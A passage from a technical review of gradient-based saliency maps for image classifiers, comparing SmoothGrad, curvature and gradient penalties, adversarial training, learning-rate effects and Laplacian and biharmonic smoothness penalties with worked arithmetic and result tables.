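| ResNet101 | 0.14 / 0.69 | 102 / 30 | 0.18 / 0.40 |
| EfficientNet | 0.05 / 0.35 | 17 / 19 | 0.25 / 0.36 |
| MobileNetV4 | 0.11 / 0.90 | 24 / 23 | 0.08 / 0.17 |
| ViT-Base | 0.05 / 0.47 | 12 / 21 | 0.37 / 0.54 |
| EVA-02 | 0.04 / 0.66 | 17 / 134 | 0.39 / 0.56 |
| DeiT3 | 0.04 / 0.64 | 40 / 42 | 0.43 / 0.64 |

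SmoothGrad's maps changed 5 to 17 times less in absolute terms. In relative terms, meaning the percentage change in the map divided by the percentage change in the image, SmoothGrad was clearly steadier on only two of the six networks. Much of its apparent stability may therefore come from its smaller scores.

SmoothGrad had the lowest (worst) insertion score of six methods on every network. But its maps overlapped more with the labelled object than Integrated Gradients maps did, also on every network. Smoothed maps can therefore look more convincing while ranking pixels less accurately.

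### Expected frequency and the explanation gap

*On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, the 2025 paper by Mehrpanah and colleagues, attempts to measure how far smoothing takes a map from the network it should explain. The paper first defines a map's expected frequency:

EF = ∫ ω S(ω) dω

Here ω is spatial frequency and S(ω) is the share of the map's power at that frequency, averaged over all directions. A map with 90 per cent of its power at 0.1 cycles per pixel and 10 per cent at 0.5 has an expected frequency of 0.14. Before calculating S, the researchers replace each pixel's score with its rank, so the overall size of the gradient doesn't matter.

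If f is the network and f̃ is the smoother function whose gradient the map really shows, the explanation gap is

G(f, f̃) = ∫ ‖∇f(x) − ∇f̃(x)‖² dx

over the training data. The plain input gradient has a gap of zero because f̃ is f itself. For many saliency methods nobody can write f̃ down, so the paper uses a proxy, the absolute difference in expected frequency between the input gradient and the map:

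ΔEF = |EF(input gradient) − EF(map)|

Smoothing reduces function frequency, but EF measures spatial frequency, so the proxy depends on the paper's theorem linking the two. The proof models the network as a weighted sum of similarities between the image and the training images.

If we plot the brightness of one row of pixels in the image and of the same row in a training image, the difference between the images passes through zero where the two lines cross. For a ReLU network, the similarity function has a sharp peak at zero difference, so its slope jumps from positive to negative there, and the saliency map has a sharp edge at that position. A rounder peak, which the paper associates with smoother activations, makes the transition gradual. The proof assumes that neighbouring pixels have similar values and that the lines cross somewhere.

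The theorem's prediction failed for a vision transformer. ViT-B/16 trained on Imagenette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, had a slightly lower expected frequency with ReLU (0.239) than with the smoother GELU (0.248). Mehrpanah and colleagues suggest that the similarity function in their proof may not suit transformers.

The main comparison uses two small convolutional networks, also trained on Imagenette. One has ReLU activations and the other has softplus with β = 0.9 from the start of training. All values are multiplied by 10⁴.

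| Method | ReLU: EF | ReLU: ΔEF | Softplus: EF | Softplus: ΔEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.390 | 0 | 0.202 | 0 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.286 | 0.104 | 0.196 | 0.005 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.396 | 0.007 | 0.205 | 0.003 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.300 | 0.090 | 0.202 | 0 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.394 | 0.005 | 0.204 | 0.002 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.293 | 0.097 | 0.177 | 0.025 |

On the ReLU network, SmoothGrad lowers the expected frequency by about a quarter, from 0.390 to 0.286, and has the largest gap in the table. The numbers support the reviewer's concern, although the paper didn't test β-smoothing itself.

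ΔEF is a weak stand-in for the gap, however, because a small value doesn't show that a map agrees with the input gradient, although a large one does show that they differ. It is justified by a result in the simplified model: as the similarity function becomes very sharp or very smooth, G and ΔEF grow or shrink at the same rate. That doesn't make them equal for a particular map. ΔEF also ignores shifts and rotations, which Mehrpanah and colleagues count as an advantage, so it is zero between a map that highlights the left side of a picture and the mirror image of that map.

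Integrated Gradients, for example, has a ΔEF of only 0.007, about a fifteenth of SmoothGrad's. But when Zhang and Farnia measured the distance between maps, Integrated Gradients was 0.34 from the input gradient on CIFAR-10 and 0.40 on ImageNet, similar to their results for SmoothGrad. The two sets of measurements used different networks, but that is unlikely to explain such a large discrepancy. The proxy is unnecessary for SmoothGrad and β-smoothing, because both produce the gradient of f̃, which can be compared with the input gradient pixel by pixel.

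The softplus network avoids the objection because its plain input gradient comes directly from the network that makes the predictions. That gradient has an expected frequency of 0.202, well below what SmoothGrad achieves on the ReLU network, and applying SmoothGrad as well changes it by only 0.005. The comparison is limited because the researchers stopped training each network at 60 per cent validation accuracy to keep the two comparable. When they let training continue, networks with smoother activations ended up less accurate.

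## Training networks with lower curvature

Developers who train a network to be smooth don't need a smoothed substitute for its saliency map. They can make the network smooth directly by penalising curvature, or indirectly through the gradient, the layers or the learning rate.

### The Hessian penalty

In their 2020 paper, Dombrowski and colleagues add the size of the Hessian to the training loss:

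L = L₀ + ζ Σ ‖H(x)‖²

L₀ is the ordinary classification loss, and the sum runs over the training images. ‖H(x)‖² is the sum of the squared entries of the Hessian for the winning class, and its square root limits how far a small step can change the saliency map. ζ sets the strength of the penalty.

Computing the whole Hessian takes one backward pass per pixel value, which means 3,072 passes for a CIFAR-10 image and 150,528 for a 224 × 224 colour photograph. A random vector v, whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, gives a much cheaper estimate:

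‖H‖² = E[‖Hv‖²]

The identity holds because the average of v_i v_j is 1 when i = j and 0 otherwise, so the cross terms cancel. For a Hessian with rows (3, 1) and (1, 2), the squared entries add up to 15. The vector (1, 1) gives Hv = (4, 3), with a squared length of 25, and (1, −1) gives Hv = (2, −1), with a squared length of 5, so the average squared length is also 15.

Computing Hv takes two backward passes and doesn't require building H. The first pass gives the gradient ∇g, and its dot product with v is the single number v·∇g. The second pass goes back through that calculation to give Hv. Training then adjusts the weights to reduce ‖Hv‖².

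With one random vector per image, the estimate had a relative error of about 6 per cent, and averaging over a batch of images reduces the error further. The estimate is this precise only if the curvature is spread over many directions. In the two-pixel ripple model, whose Hessian has a single non-zero entry, the standard deviation of one estimate is 1.4 times the true value.

The penalty needs a smooth activation function, because the second derivative of ReLU is zero wherever it exists. The penalty also doesn't measure the kinks from max-pooling, and the network in these experiments has two max-pooling layers.

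### Weight decay, softplus and the Hessian penalty on CIFAR-10

Dombrowski and colleagues compared the penalty with two simpler methods that lower the theoretical limit on the Hessian. The first, weight decay, shrinks every weight slightly at each training step. The second is training with softplus from the start instead of substituting it afterwards. They trained a small convolutional network on CIFAR-10 more than 100 times, with different combinations of settings.

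Each network was tested by adding Gaussian noise to all 10,000 test images and measuring the Pearson correlation between each image's gradient maps with and without the noise. The table gives the results for noise with a standard deviation of 2.5 per cent of the pixel range, or about six grey levels.

| Training | Accuracy | Map correlation | Mean Hessian norm |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU, no extra measures | 85.75% | 0.32 | – |
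| ReLU, weight decay 0.0005 | 88.63% | 0.45 | – |
| ReLU, weight decay 0.005 | 86.10% | 0.62 | – |
| Softplus, β = 10 | 85.61% | 0.34 | 504 |
| Softplus, β = 1 | 85.60% | 0.61 | 59 |
| Softplus, β = 10, ζ = 10⁻⁶ | 85.74% | 0.73 | 21 |
| Softplus, β = 10, ζ = 10⁻⁴ | 84.12% | 0.90 | 3.2 |
| All three (0.0005, β = 10, ζ = 10⁻⁶) | 88.24% | 0.73 | 18 |

Moderate weight decay improved both accuracy and stability. Raising it to 0.01 cut accuracy to 81.4 per cent and barely improved stability. Softplus made little difference at β = 10 but a large one at β = 1, where it reduced accuracy very little when used alone. When combined with weight decay of 0.0005, however, networks with β = 1 were about two percentage points less accurate than those with β = 10.

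The Hessian penalty had the largest effect. At ζ = 10⁻⁶, the mean Hessian norm fell from 504 to 21 and the average weight norm only from 30 to 22, so the penalty did not work mainly by shrinking the weights.

Dombrowski and colleagues report that combining the three methods gives the most benefit, which is true of accuracy and stability taken together. The stability in the last row comes from the Hessian penalty, since the same penalty without weight decay gives the same correlation of 0.73. Weight decay adds only 2.5 points of accuracy. A stronger weight decay of 0.005 with the same penalty made the maps less stable, lowering the correlation to 0.66 even though the Hessian norm dropped to 6.3. The gradient had probably shrunk too, and the correlation depends on the size of the Hessian relative to the gradient.

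The penalty seems to reduce accuracy only slightly. Softplus with weight decay reached 88.84 per cent without the penalty and 88.24 per cent with it. Differences of this size may be chance, since accuracy sometimes jumped between neighbouring settings. With β = 0.5 and no weight decay, for example, accuracy was 81.9 per cent with a penalty of 10⁻⁷ and 85.5 per cent with one ten times stronger. At ζ = 10⁻² without weight decay, however, accuracy fell substantially, to about 80 per cent.

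All five saliency methods in the study became more stable on the network with all three measures.

| Method | Original network | All three measures |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.32 | 0.73 |
| Gradient × Input | 0.44 | 0.76 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.53 | 0.82 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.78 | 0.94 |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | 0.91 | 0.98 |

### Random noise is an easier test than an attack

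The paper perturbs its images with random noise rather than searching for the most damaging change, although it calls them adversarially perturbed. The appendix adds two more kinds of random noise, Laplace and salt-and-pepper, but no targeted attacks.

Laplace noise gave almost the same results as Gaussian noise. Softplus and the Hessian penalty helped less against salt-and-pepper noise, which turns a few pixels fully white or black. This is probably because the penalty controls the gradient only close to each training image, and a pixel that jumps from dark to white moves the image far from the original.

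The Hessian penalty is particularly well suited to the Gaussian test. For a small change δ, the gradient changes by about Hδ. If δ is random noise with standard deviation σ, the average squared change is

E[‖Hδ‖²] = σ²‖H‖²

This is the penalty multiplied by a constant, so training minimised nearly what the test measured. A deliberate attack instead moves the image in the direction that changes the gradient fastest, at a rate set by the Hessian's largest eigenvalue. Suppose one Hessian has a single non-zero eigenvalue of 10 and another has 100 eigenvalues of 1. Both have a norm of 10, and random noise changes both gradients by the same amount on average. But the worst step of a given length changes the first gradient ten times as much as the second.

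A noise test may be a poor guide to how well a saliency method resists attacks. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 0.91 on the noise test with the untreated CIFAR-10 network, yet the 2019 attack on VGG-16 made it produce maps the attacker chose.

### Penalising the size of the gradient

An older and simpler penalty uses only first derivatives. Ross and Doshi-Velez (2018) proposed adding the squared length of the loss's input gradient to the training loss:

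L = L₀ + λ‖∇ₓL₀‖²

Penalizing the squared input gradient, which was meant to make predictions robust, also acts on fast ripples. If we apply this penalty directly to the output of the two-pixel model y + 0.001 sin(10,000x), the squared gradient averages 51, with 50 coming from the ripple and 1 from the trend in y. Training could therefore eliminate nearly all of the penalty by removing a ripple that moves the output by only 0.001.

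In general, a wave with amplitude a and function frequency ω adds a²ω²/2 to the average squared gradient and a²ω⁴/2 to the average squared second derivative. A Hessian penalty is therefore more selective. For the ripple it comes to 5 billion, and for the trend it is zero. (Laplacian and biharmonic penalties apply the same two powers to spatial frequency.)

The gradient penalty also penalizes models whose saliency maps are already constant. The linear model 3x₁ − x₂ + 0.5x₃ has the same map at every input, but its squared gradient norm is 10.25. A penalty on the Hessian would be zero for this model.

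Srinivas, Matoba and colleagues, in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, argue that the gradient penalty unintentionally penalised the Hessian too. In a 2026 study, Mehrpanah and colleagues found that the penalty had mixed effects on saliency maps. They call it explicit curvature regularisation, although it penalises the gradient. They measured how far an attack turns the gradient map on a scale of 0 to 2. The penalty cut this change from 0.61 to 0.11 for a ResNet-50 on Imagenette and from 0.27 to 0.20 for a ResNet-34 on STL-10, but raised it from 0.35 to 0.57 for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10.

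### Penalising the largest curvature

Since the largest eigenvalue limits what a deliberate attack can do, it is a natural thing to penalise. Wang, Ramkumar and colleagues (2020), in *Smoothed Geometry for Robust Attribution*, do this with a method they call Smooth Surface Regularization. It works on ReLU networks because it uses the Hessian of the training loss, which includes the curved softmax function. Between kinks, that Hessian is

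H = W(diag(p) − ppᵀ)Wᵀ

Each column of W is the input gradient of one class score, and p is the list of class probabilities. For a CIFAR-10 image, H has 3,072 rows and columns, but it equals BBᵀ, where B has only ten columns. The 10 × 10 matrix BᵀB has the same non-zero eigenvalues as H, so the largest eigenvalue of H can be computed from this smaller matrix.

With two classes, the formula is simple enough to compare with the gradient penalty. Let p be the probability of the correct class and w the difference between the two classes' score gradients. The largest eigenvalue is p(1 − p)‖w‖², and the squared gradient of the loss is (1 − p)²‖w‖². For ‖w‖ = 10, they take these values:

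| Probability of correct class | Largest eigenvalue | Squared gradient of loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 25 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.01 |

Both penalties encourage smaller differences between the network's class gradients, and both nearly vanish once its predictions are confident. Neither measures the jumps in the class scores' gradients at ReLU kinks. A network could in principle reduce either penalty by making more confident predictions without changing its kinks.

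Both loss penalties also depend only on the class probabilities. Adding the same function of the input to every class score leaves the probabilities unchanged but alters every map computed from a score. Penalties on the loss therefore guarantee nothing about maps of the raw class score, which many users plot. The Hessian penalty of Dombrowski and colleagues avoids this problem because it applies to the output that the map explains.

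Wang and colleagues tested their penalty against real attacks, including one adapted from the 2019 targeted attack. They attacked 500 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-20, changing each pixel value by at most 2, 4, 8 or 16 grey levels, and measured the cosine distance between the saliency maps before and after each attack. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the maps, so 0 means they point in the same direction. The table gives the area under the curve of distance against the base-2 logarithm of the limit. Dividing by 3, the width of the curve, gives the average distance. The first column of scores is for Gradient × Input, which their code used in place of the plain gradient.

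| Training | Gradient × Input | Integrated Gradients | SmoothGrad | Training accuracy | Hours per epoch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.59 | – | – |
| Largest-curvature penalty | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.31 | 81.2% | 0.18 |
| Adversarial training | 0.47 | 0.29 | 0.39 | 82.9% | 0.24 |
| IG-NORM | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 49.5% | 0.44 |

The penalty reduced the average distance for Gradient × Input from 0.24 to 0.14, equivalent to angles of about 41 and 30 degrees. This is a clear improvement, but the attack still has a considerable effect. Strengthening the penalty by raising its weight from 0.3 to 0.9 lowered training accuracy after 25 epochs from 81 to 62 per cent.

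IG-NORM, from earlier work by Chen and colleagues, searches for the nearby image whose Integrated Gradients map differs most and trains the network to reduce that difference. The trained network's maps hardly changed between nearby images, but it classified only half of its training images correctly. Stability scores are not very informative without accuracy, because a network that ignored its input would have perfectly stable maps.

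The comparison with adversarial training is less informative than it looks because the adversarial changes were so small. Pixel values in the training images ran from 0 to 255, and the changes had a total length of only 0.25, about a thousandth of that range. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training gave much better results when they rescaled the pixels to run from 0 to 1, where a change of the same length is far larger relative to the range.

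### Low-curvature networks

Penalties on individual images reduce curvature only near those images. Srinivas and colleagues instead limit it everywhere by controlling each layer. They define normalised curvature as the largest stretch of the Hessian divided by the length of the gradient:

C(x) = ‖H(x)‖₂ / (‖∇f(x)‖₂ + ε)

Here f is the training loss and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. Rescaling f leaves both C and the heatmap almost unchanged. They also found that normalised curvature was similar on training and test images, whereas the plain Hessian norm was not.

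For a chain of one-variable functions f₁ to f_L, they prove that

|f″/f′| ≤ Σ_i |f_i″/f_i′| · |f₁′ ⋯ f_i′|

The network's total curvature is the sum of each layer's normalised curvature multiplied by the slopes of all layers up to and including that one. A more complicated version holds for networks with many inputs. Keeping the layers' curvatures and slopes small therefore keeps the total small, and the calculation doesn't need any images.

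The activation function controls the bends. Ordinary softplus is awkward at low β because its value at zero is (log 2)/β and the offset builds up from layer to layer. Twenty softplus functions in a row turn an input of 0 into (log 21)/β, which is 3 at β = 1 and 30 at β = 0.1. Srinivas and colleagues subtract the offset to get centred softplus:

s₀(z) = log(1 + exp(βz))/β − (log 2)/β

The activation function maps 0 to 0 at any depth. As its parameter β falls to zero, the function approaches the line z/2, and as β grows, it approaches ReLU. The network learns a separate β for each layer.

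The slopes come from the linear layers. Dividing the weights of each convolutional or fully connected layer by the most that the layer can stretch any input leaves a maximum stretch of 1. Batch normalisation, which rescales each channel by its typical spread, needs different treatment. If one channel has a standard deviation of 0.1, the layer stretches it tenfold. Forcing this stretch down to 1 made networks diverge or fail to train, so each such layer has an adjustable cap γ instead. The penalty added to the training loss is

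λ_β Σ β_i + λ_γ Σ log γ_j

The penalty sums logarithms because the product in the theoretical bound grows too fast. Twenty caps of 2 multiply to about a million, but their natural logarithms add up to about 14. This keeps training stable, but the penalty follows the bound only loosely. It also takes little compute because it needs no second derivatives.

Srinivas and colleagues report that their networks had much lower curvature and more stable gradients than standard ones, with similar accuracy, and that training them took a fraction of the computation that adversarial training needs. They prove that if C never exceeds a limit c, moving the input a distance r changes the gradient by at most rc·exp(rc) times its original length. With r = 0.1, this bound is 11 per cent for c = 1 but 272 per cent for c = 10, so the guarantee is useful only when curvature is low. Their analysis does not cover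 self-attention layers, so it does not apply to vision transformers.

### Adversarial training and the choice of norm

Adversarial training alters each training image to increase the loss, then trains the network to classify the altered image correctly. For a small change δ, the loss rises by about δ·∇L. If each pixel value can change by at most ε, the largest possible rise is ε times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries. If instead the length of δ is at most ε, the largest rise is ε times the gradient's length. For the gradient (3, −1, 0.5) and ε = 0.01, these rises are 0.045 and 0.032. To first order, adversarial training therefore penalizes the size of the gradient, as Wang and colleagues point out.

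The limit on δ affects which gradients the training favours. The gradients (3, 0, 0) and (1.73, 1.73, 1.73) have the same length, but the absolute values of their entries add up to 3 and 5.2. Limiting δ at each pixel therefore favours the first, more concentrated map, while limiting the length of δ favours neither.

Gong, Dou and Farnia (2024) use this relationship in *Structured Gradient-based Interpretations via Norm-Regularized Adversarial Training*. They choose the norm for the adversarial changes so that the trained network's gradient maps have a desired structure, such as a few important pixels or groups of pixels. Because the structure comes from training, the maps don't need to be cleaned up afterwards, which could make them less faithful.

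A sparse map can still be unstable, because all of its importance can jump from one pixel to another. The better evidence on manipulation concerns ordinary adversarial training. Wang and colleagues attacked two ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet, one standard and one adversarially trained on changes of up to 8 grey levels per pixel value. The score for Gradient × Input improved from 0.93 on the standard network to 0.32 on the adversarially trained one, a bigger improvement than their own penalty achieved on CIFAR-10.

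### Raising the learning rate

The methods above all add something to the network or its loss, whereas Mehrpanah and colleagues change only the learning rate, the size of each training step. For ResNet-50 they raised it from 0.005 to 0.5, close to the point where training breaks down. They call the effect implicit curvature regularisation.

Larger steps favour flatter solutions, as an example with one weight shows. If the loss is aw²/2, where a is the curvature, a step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηa)w. The weight settles at zero only if a is less than 2/η. If a is larger, the weight overshoots further each time. The curvature must therefore be below 400 at a learning rate of 0.005, but below 4 at a rate of 0.5.

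This limits curvature with respect to the weights, while saliency maps use gradients with respect to the pixels. The two are related because a network multiplies pixels by weights. For a single unit with output g(w·x), the gradient with respect to the weights is g′x and the gradient with respect to the pixels is g′w. If the weight gradient is small, the pixel gradient is too, unless the weights are large compared with the pixel values. The theorem extends this to many layers by assuming that a similar ratio does not fall as the learning rate rises. Mehrpanah and colleagues checked this assumption only on a three-layer network trained on handwritten digits.

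The proof also replaces the full Hessian with its softmax part, which is the matrix Wang and colleagues penalise. For a ReLU network, this again leaves out the kinks.

In the main experiments, networks were trained on Imagenette until they reached a set training loss. The table shows validation accuracy and the change in the gradient map under attack. Vision transformers became unstable at high learning rates, so ViT-B/16 used a rate of 0.1 for most of the network and 0.01 for its final classifier, up from 0.001. It also used GELU instead of softplus as the smooth activation.

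| Training | ResNet-50: accuracy | ResNet-50: map change | ViT-B/16: accuracy | ViT-B/16: map change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smooth activation from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smooth activation after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Gradient penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
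| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Sharpness-aware minimisation trains the network to keep its loss low even after the worst small change to its weights. Training with a high learning rate matched the gradient penalty on stability, and its accuracy was within a point. Training with the gradient penalty took about four times as long, whereas raising the learning rate adds no computation to a training step.

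Replacing ReLU with softplus (β = 1) in the trained ResNet-50, as post-hoc smoothing does, reduced its accuracy to 10 per cent (third row), which is chance level for ten classes. β-smoothing avoids this loss because it still classifies with the original network and uses the softplus copy only to compute the map. However, the perfectly stable map then describes a copy that classifies images no better than chance.

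Results on smaller datasets were less clear. On CIFAR-10, the high learning rate reduced the map change for a ResNet-18 from 0.35 to 0.24, but adversarial training reduced it to 0.18 and training with softplus from the start reduced it to 0.08. The high learning rate also did not help with maps built from a transformer's attention weights. For attention rollout, which combines these weights across layers, it increased the change from 0.12 to 0.35.

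The comparison with the baseline may overstate the method's benefit. The original training recipe for ResNets started at a learning rate of 0.1, twenty times the low rate in the table, so many developers may already have part of this benefit.

A more serious doubt is that the attack may have missed more damaging changes nearby. It took only ten steps, and its limit on the length of δ allowed an average change of far less than one grey level per pixel value. It also relied on the curvature of softmax to choose the direction of each step, and a high learning rate reduces that curvature, so the attack may have had little to guide it.

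The paper's test with random noise supports this suspicion. Noise changed the gradient maps of the ResNet-50 with the high learning rate by 0.15 on average, more than the attack did (0.10). Noise also changed the maps more than the attack did for the gradient penalty (0.15 against 0.11) and for softplus from the start (0.15 against 0.10). Unless the noise was much larger than the attack's changes, the attack did not find the worst case. On the network with the low learning rate, noise changed the maps by 0.23, so the high rate does seem to help, but by much less than the drop from 0.61 to 0.10 under attack suggests. A longer attack guided by a softplus copy, like the one on VGG-16, would be a fairer test of these networks.

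## Laplacian and biharmonic penalties in convolutional image models

Laplacian and biharmonic penalties limit how much values change from one pixel to the next within a single map, kernel or image, whereas curvature penalties limit how much a saliency map changes from one image to the next. Researchers have applied Laplacian and biharmonic penalties, or filters with much the same effect, to network weights, convolution kernels, feature maps and images that visualise what a network has learned. All these methods reduce high spatial frequencies, but a smooth saliency map can still be easy to manipulate.

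### The two penalties in pixels and in frequencies

Let a be an array of numbers on a pixel grid. The five-point Laplacian compares each number with its four nearest neighbours:

(Δa)_{i,j} = a_{i+1,j} + a_{i−1,j} + a_{i,j+1} + a_{i,j−1} − 4a_{i,j}

The Laplacian penalty E₁ adds up the squared differences between neighbours, and the biharmonic penalty E₂ adds up the squares of the Laplacian:

E₁(a) = Σ [(a_{i+1,j} − a_{i,j})² + (a_{i,j+1} − a_{i,j})²]

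E₂(a) = Σ [(Δa)_{i,j}]²

The penalties are named after the operators in their derivatives. The derivative of E₁ with respect to a is −2Δa, while that of E₂ is 2Δ(Δa), and the repeated Laplacian is called the biharmonic operator. On an even ramp from dark to light, every step adds to E₁, but E₂ is zero away from the borders because each pixel equals the average of its neighbours. The biharmonic penalty therefore penalizes changes in slope rather than steady slopes.

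If the grid wraps around at its edges, the Laplacian leaves the shape of a wave unchanged and multiplies it by −λ. For a wave with frequencies ω₁ and ω₂, in radians per pixel across and down the image,

λ = 4 sin²(ω₁/2) + 4 sin²(ω₂/2)

With â for the Fourier transform of a and N for the number of pixels, the penalties become

E₁ = (1/N) Σ λ|â|² and E₂ = (1/N) Σ λ²|â|²

At low spatial frequencies, λ is almost exactly ω₁² + ω₂², so the Laplacian and biharmonic penalties weight frequency by its square and its fourth power, respectively. This approximation overestimates the penalty on the highest frequencies. For a one-pixel checkerboard, λ is 8, but ω₁² + ω₂² is about 19.7.

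### A checkerboard and a slow wave

On a checkerboard of +1 and −1, neighbouring pixels differ by 2, and there are two neighbouring pairs per pixel, so E₁ is 8 per pixel. The Laplacian is 8 or −8 everywhere, so E₂ is 64 per pixel. A horizontal wave with a period of 32 pixels and the same power has λ = 4 sin²(π/32) = 0.0384. The Laplacian penalty is therefore about 208 times as large for the checkerboard as for the wave, and the biharmonic penalty is about 43,000 times as large.

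The penalties matter only when weighed against another goal, such as keeping an array a close to a given array b. If we minimise Σ(a − b)² + μE(a), the Laplacian penalty multiplies each wave in b by 1/(1 + μλ), and the biharmonic penalty multiplies it by 1/(1 + μλ²). The table uses μ = 1.125 for the Laplacian penalty and μ = 0.141 for the biharmonic one, so that both shrink the checkerboard to a tenth of its amplitude.

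| Pattern | E₁ per pixel | E₂ per pixel | Amplitude left by E₁ | Amplitude left by E₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wave, period 32 | 0.038 | 0.0015 | 96% | 100% |
| Wave, period 8 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 60% | 95% |
| Wave, period 4 | 2 | 4 | 31% | 64% |
| One-pixel stripes | 4 | 16 | 18% | 31% |
| Checkerboard | 8 | 64 | 10% | 10% |

The biharmonic penalty separates high frequencies from low ones more sharply than the Laplacian penalty does. It removes as much of the checkerboard but keeps nearly all of the wave with a period of 8 pixels, which might be the outline of an object.

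No published study appears to name a biharmonic penalty in an image classifier, so the case for choosing it over the Laplacian penalty rests on this arithmetic. However, Paria, Santara and colleagues (2016) use the penalty under the name "visualization loss" in *Visualization Regularizers for Neural Network based Image Recognition*. They filter an array of weights with a Laplacian kernel and sum the squares, which gives the biharmonic energy.

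Their kernel has 8 at the centre and −1 at all eight neighbours, including the diagonals. For slow waves it gives three times the five-point Laplacian, so the penalty is nine times E₂, a constant factor that adjusting the penalty's strength can offset. At high frequencies, however, the penalty on the checkerboard is only about 4,800 times that on the slow wave, and the penalty on one-pixel stripes is more than twice that on the checkerboard.

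In *Smooth Model Compression without Fine-Tuning*, Runkel, Kuete Meli and colleagues (2025) also penalise second differences of weights, but they take them across neighbouring output channels of a layer and sum absolute values instead of squares. The penalty is meant to make networks easier to compress. It doesn't act on spatial frequency, because output channels have no position in the image.

### Smooth maps that change and rough maps that don't

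The linear model with checkerboard weights, described earlier, has a saliency map that is as rough as the pixel grid allows but is the same for every image.

The model g(x) = A sin(k u·x) has the opposite properties. Let u be a smooth pattern of length 1, such as the wave with a period of 32 pixels. The map, Ak cos(k u·x) u, has the smooth pattern of u at every image. If θ = k u·x, moving the image by (π − 2θ)/k along u changes θ to π − θ. The output stays the same because sin(π − θ) = sin θ, but every score changes sign because cos(π − θ) = −cos θ. Since θ repeats every 2π, a step no longer than π/k is always enough. On a grey image of 224 × 224 pixels with k = 5, such a step changes no pixel by more than about one grey level.

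A heatmap of absolute values would hide this reversal. It would not hide the change in a model with two smooth patterns, u and v, at right angles to each other:

g(x) = A sin(k u·x) + A sin(k v·x)

At an image where u·x = 0 and v·x = π/(2k), the output is A and the saliency map is Ak u. At a nearby image where these two values are swapped, the output is still A, but the saliency map is Ak v. If u varies horizontally and v varies vertically, the heatmap changes from vertical stripes to horizontal ones.

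A penalty on the map's roughness would favour the unstable sine-wave model over the linear one. If the checkerboard weights have a Euclidean norm of 1 and Ak is also 1, E₁ is 8 for the linear model's map and averages 0.019 for the sine-wave model's map. The Hessian penalty favours the linear model instead.

Smoothness across pixels does protect against changes of sufficiently high frequency. If none of a network's saliency maps, at any image, contains spatial frequencies above some cut-off, then adding a change δ that contains only frequencies above it has no effect on the output. As the image moves from x to x + δ, the output changes at a rate equal to the dot product of the saliency map and δ, which is always zero because waves of different frequencies are orthogonal. Since this holds at every image, adding δ doesn't change the saliency map either.

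Such a network would not respond to speckled manipulations and would do better in tests with random noise. If the cut-off were halfway up the frequency range in both directions, only a quarter of the noise power would reach the network. But an attacker could still use a smooth δ, as in the sine models, and the network could not detect any real detail above the cut-off. A penalty of ordinary strength only reduces the high frequencies, so both effects are weaker.

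### Penalising weights and input gradients

Paria and colleagues wanted a network's learned features to look less noisy. They define the visualisation of a unit as the input of length 1 that activates it most. For a unit in the first layer, that input is the unit's weights w divided by their length, so they penalise the squared Laplacian of w. The penalty's derivative takes two convolutions, which require about as much computation as ordinary weight decay.

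In a fully connected network, this penalty also smooths the saliency map. The input gradient is a sum of first-layer weight patterns,

M(x) = Σ c_n(x) w_n

where c_n(x) is the derivative of the class score with respect to the weighted sum computed by unit n. The square root of E₂ obeys the triangle inequality, so

√E₂(M) ≤ Σ |c_n(x)| √E₂(w_n)

Smooth weights and moderate coefficients therefore guarantee a smooth map. Nothing in the penalty stops the coefficients c_n(x) from changing abruptly between neighbouring images.

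The argument doesn't carry over to the convolutional networks in the same paper. In those networks, Paria and colleagues penalised the first fully connected layer after the last convolution, whose weights form small images over the final feature maps. The convolutions and pooling layers between those weights and the pixels could still add high frequencies. *Stable Architectures for Deep Neural Networks* (2017) treats each class's final classification weights as an image function and proposes similar penalties on them, borrowed from image processing, but its network keeps images at full size throughout.

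Paria and colleagues report test accuracy only.

| Data and network | No weight penalty | Weight decay | Squared Laplacian |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected | 98.61% | 98.75% | 98.81% |
| MNIST, convolutional | 99.21% | 99.16% | 99.27% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 80.49% | – | 82.09% |

Of the 10,000 MNIST test images, the first network classified 6 more correctly with the penalty than with weight decay, and the second classified 11 more. The gain on CIFAR-10 is larger, but that network also had weight decay on its other layers, and Paria and colleagues report no result for weight decay alone. A version of the penalty that sums absolute values did slightly better on both convolutional networks. Paria and colleagues did not compute saliency maps, so their experiments did not test whether the maps became harder to manipulate.

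A penalty on the saliency map itself would add μE₁(M) or μE₂(M) to the loss for each training image. Like the Hessian penalty, it needs a second backward pass, but it works with ReLU because it uses only first derivatives. The older gradient penalty is a special case that gives all spatial frequencies the same weight. A network can lower any of these three penalties by shrinking its gradient without changing the map's pattern, so a fair measure of smoothness would divide the penalty by ‖M‖².

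*Spectral Regularization as a Safety-Critical Inductive Bias* introduces a similar method, Fourier Gradient Regularization, which penalises the high-frequency components of input gradients during training. On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, it more than doubled accuracy under attack and left accuracy on ordinary images almost unchanged. *Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (2023) also regularises the spectrum of input gradients, and reports that attacks on a network's predictions have power spectra that match the network's own sensitivity to each frequency. This fits the expectation that an attacker's δ takes on the spatial pattern to which the network responds most. It also means that a penalty on high frequencies can push attacks towards low frequencies without stopping them.

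### Convolution kernels

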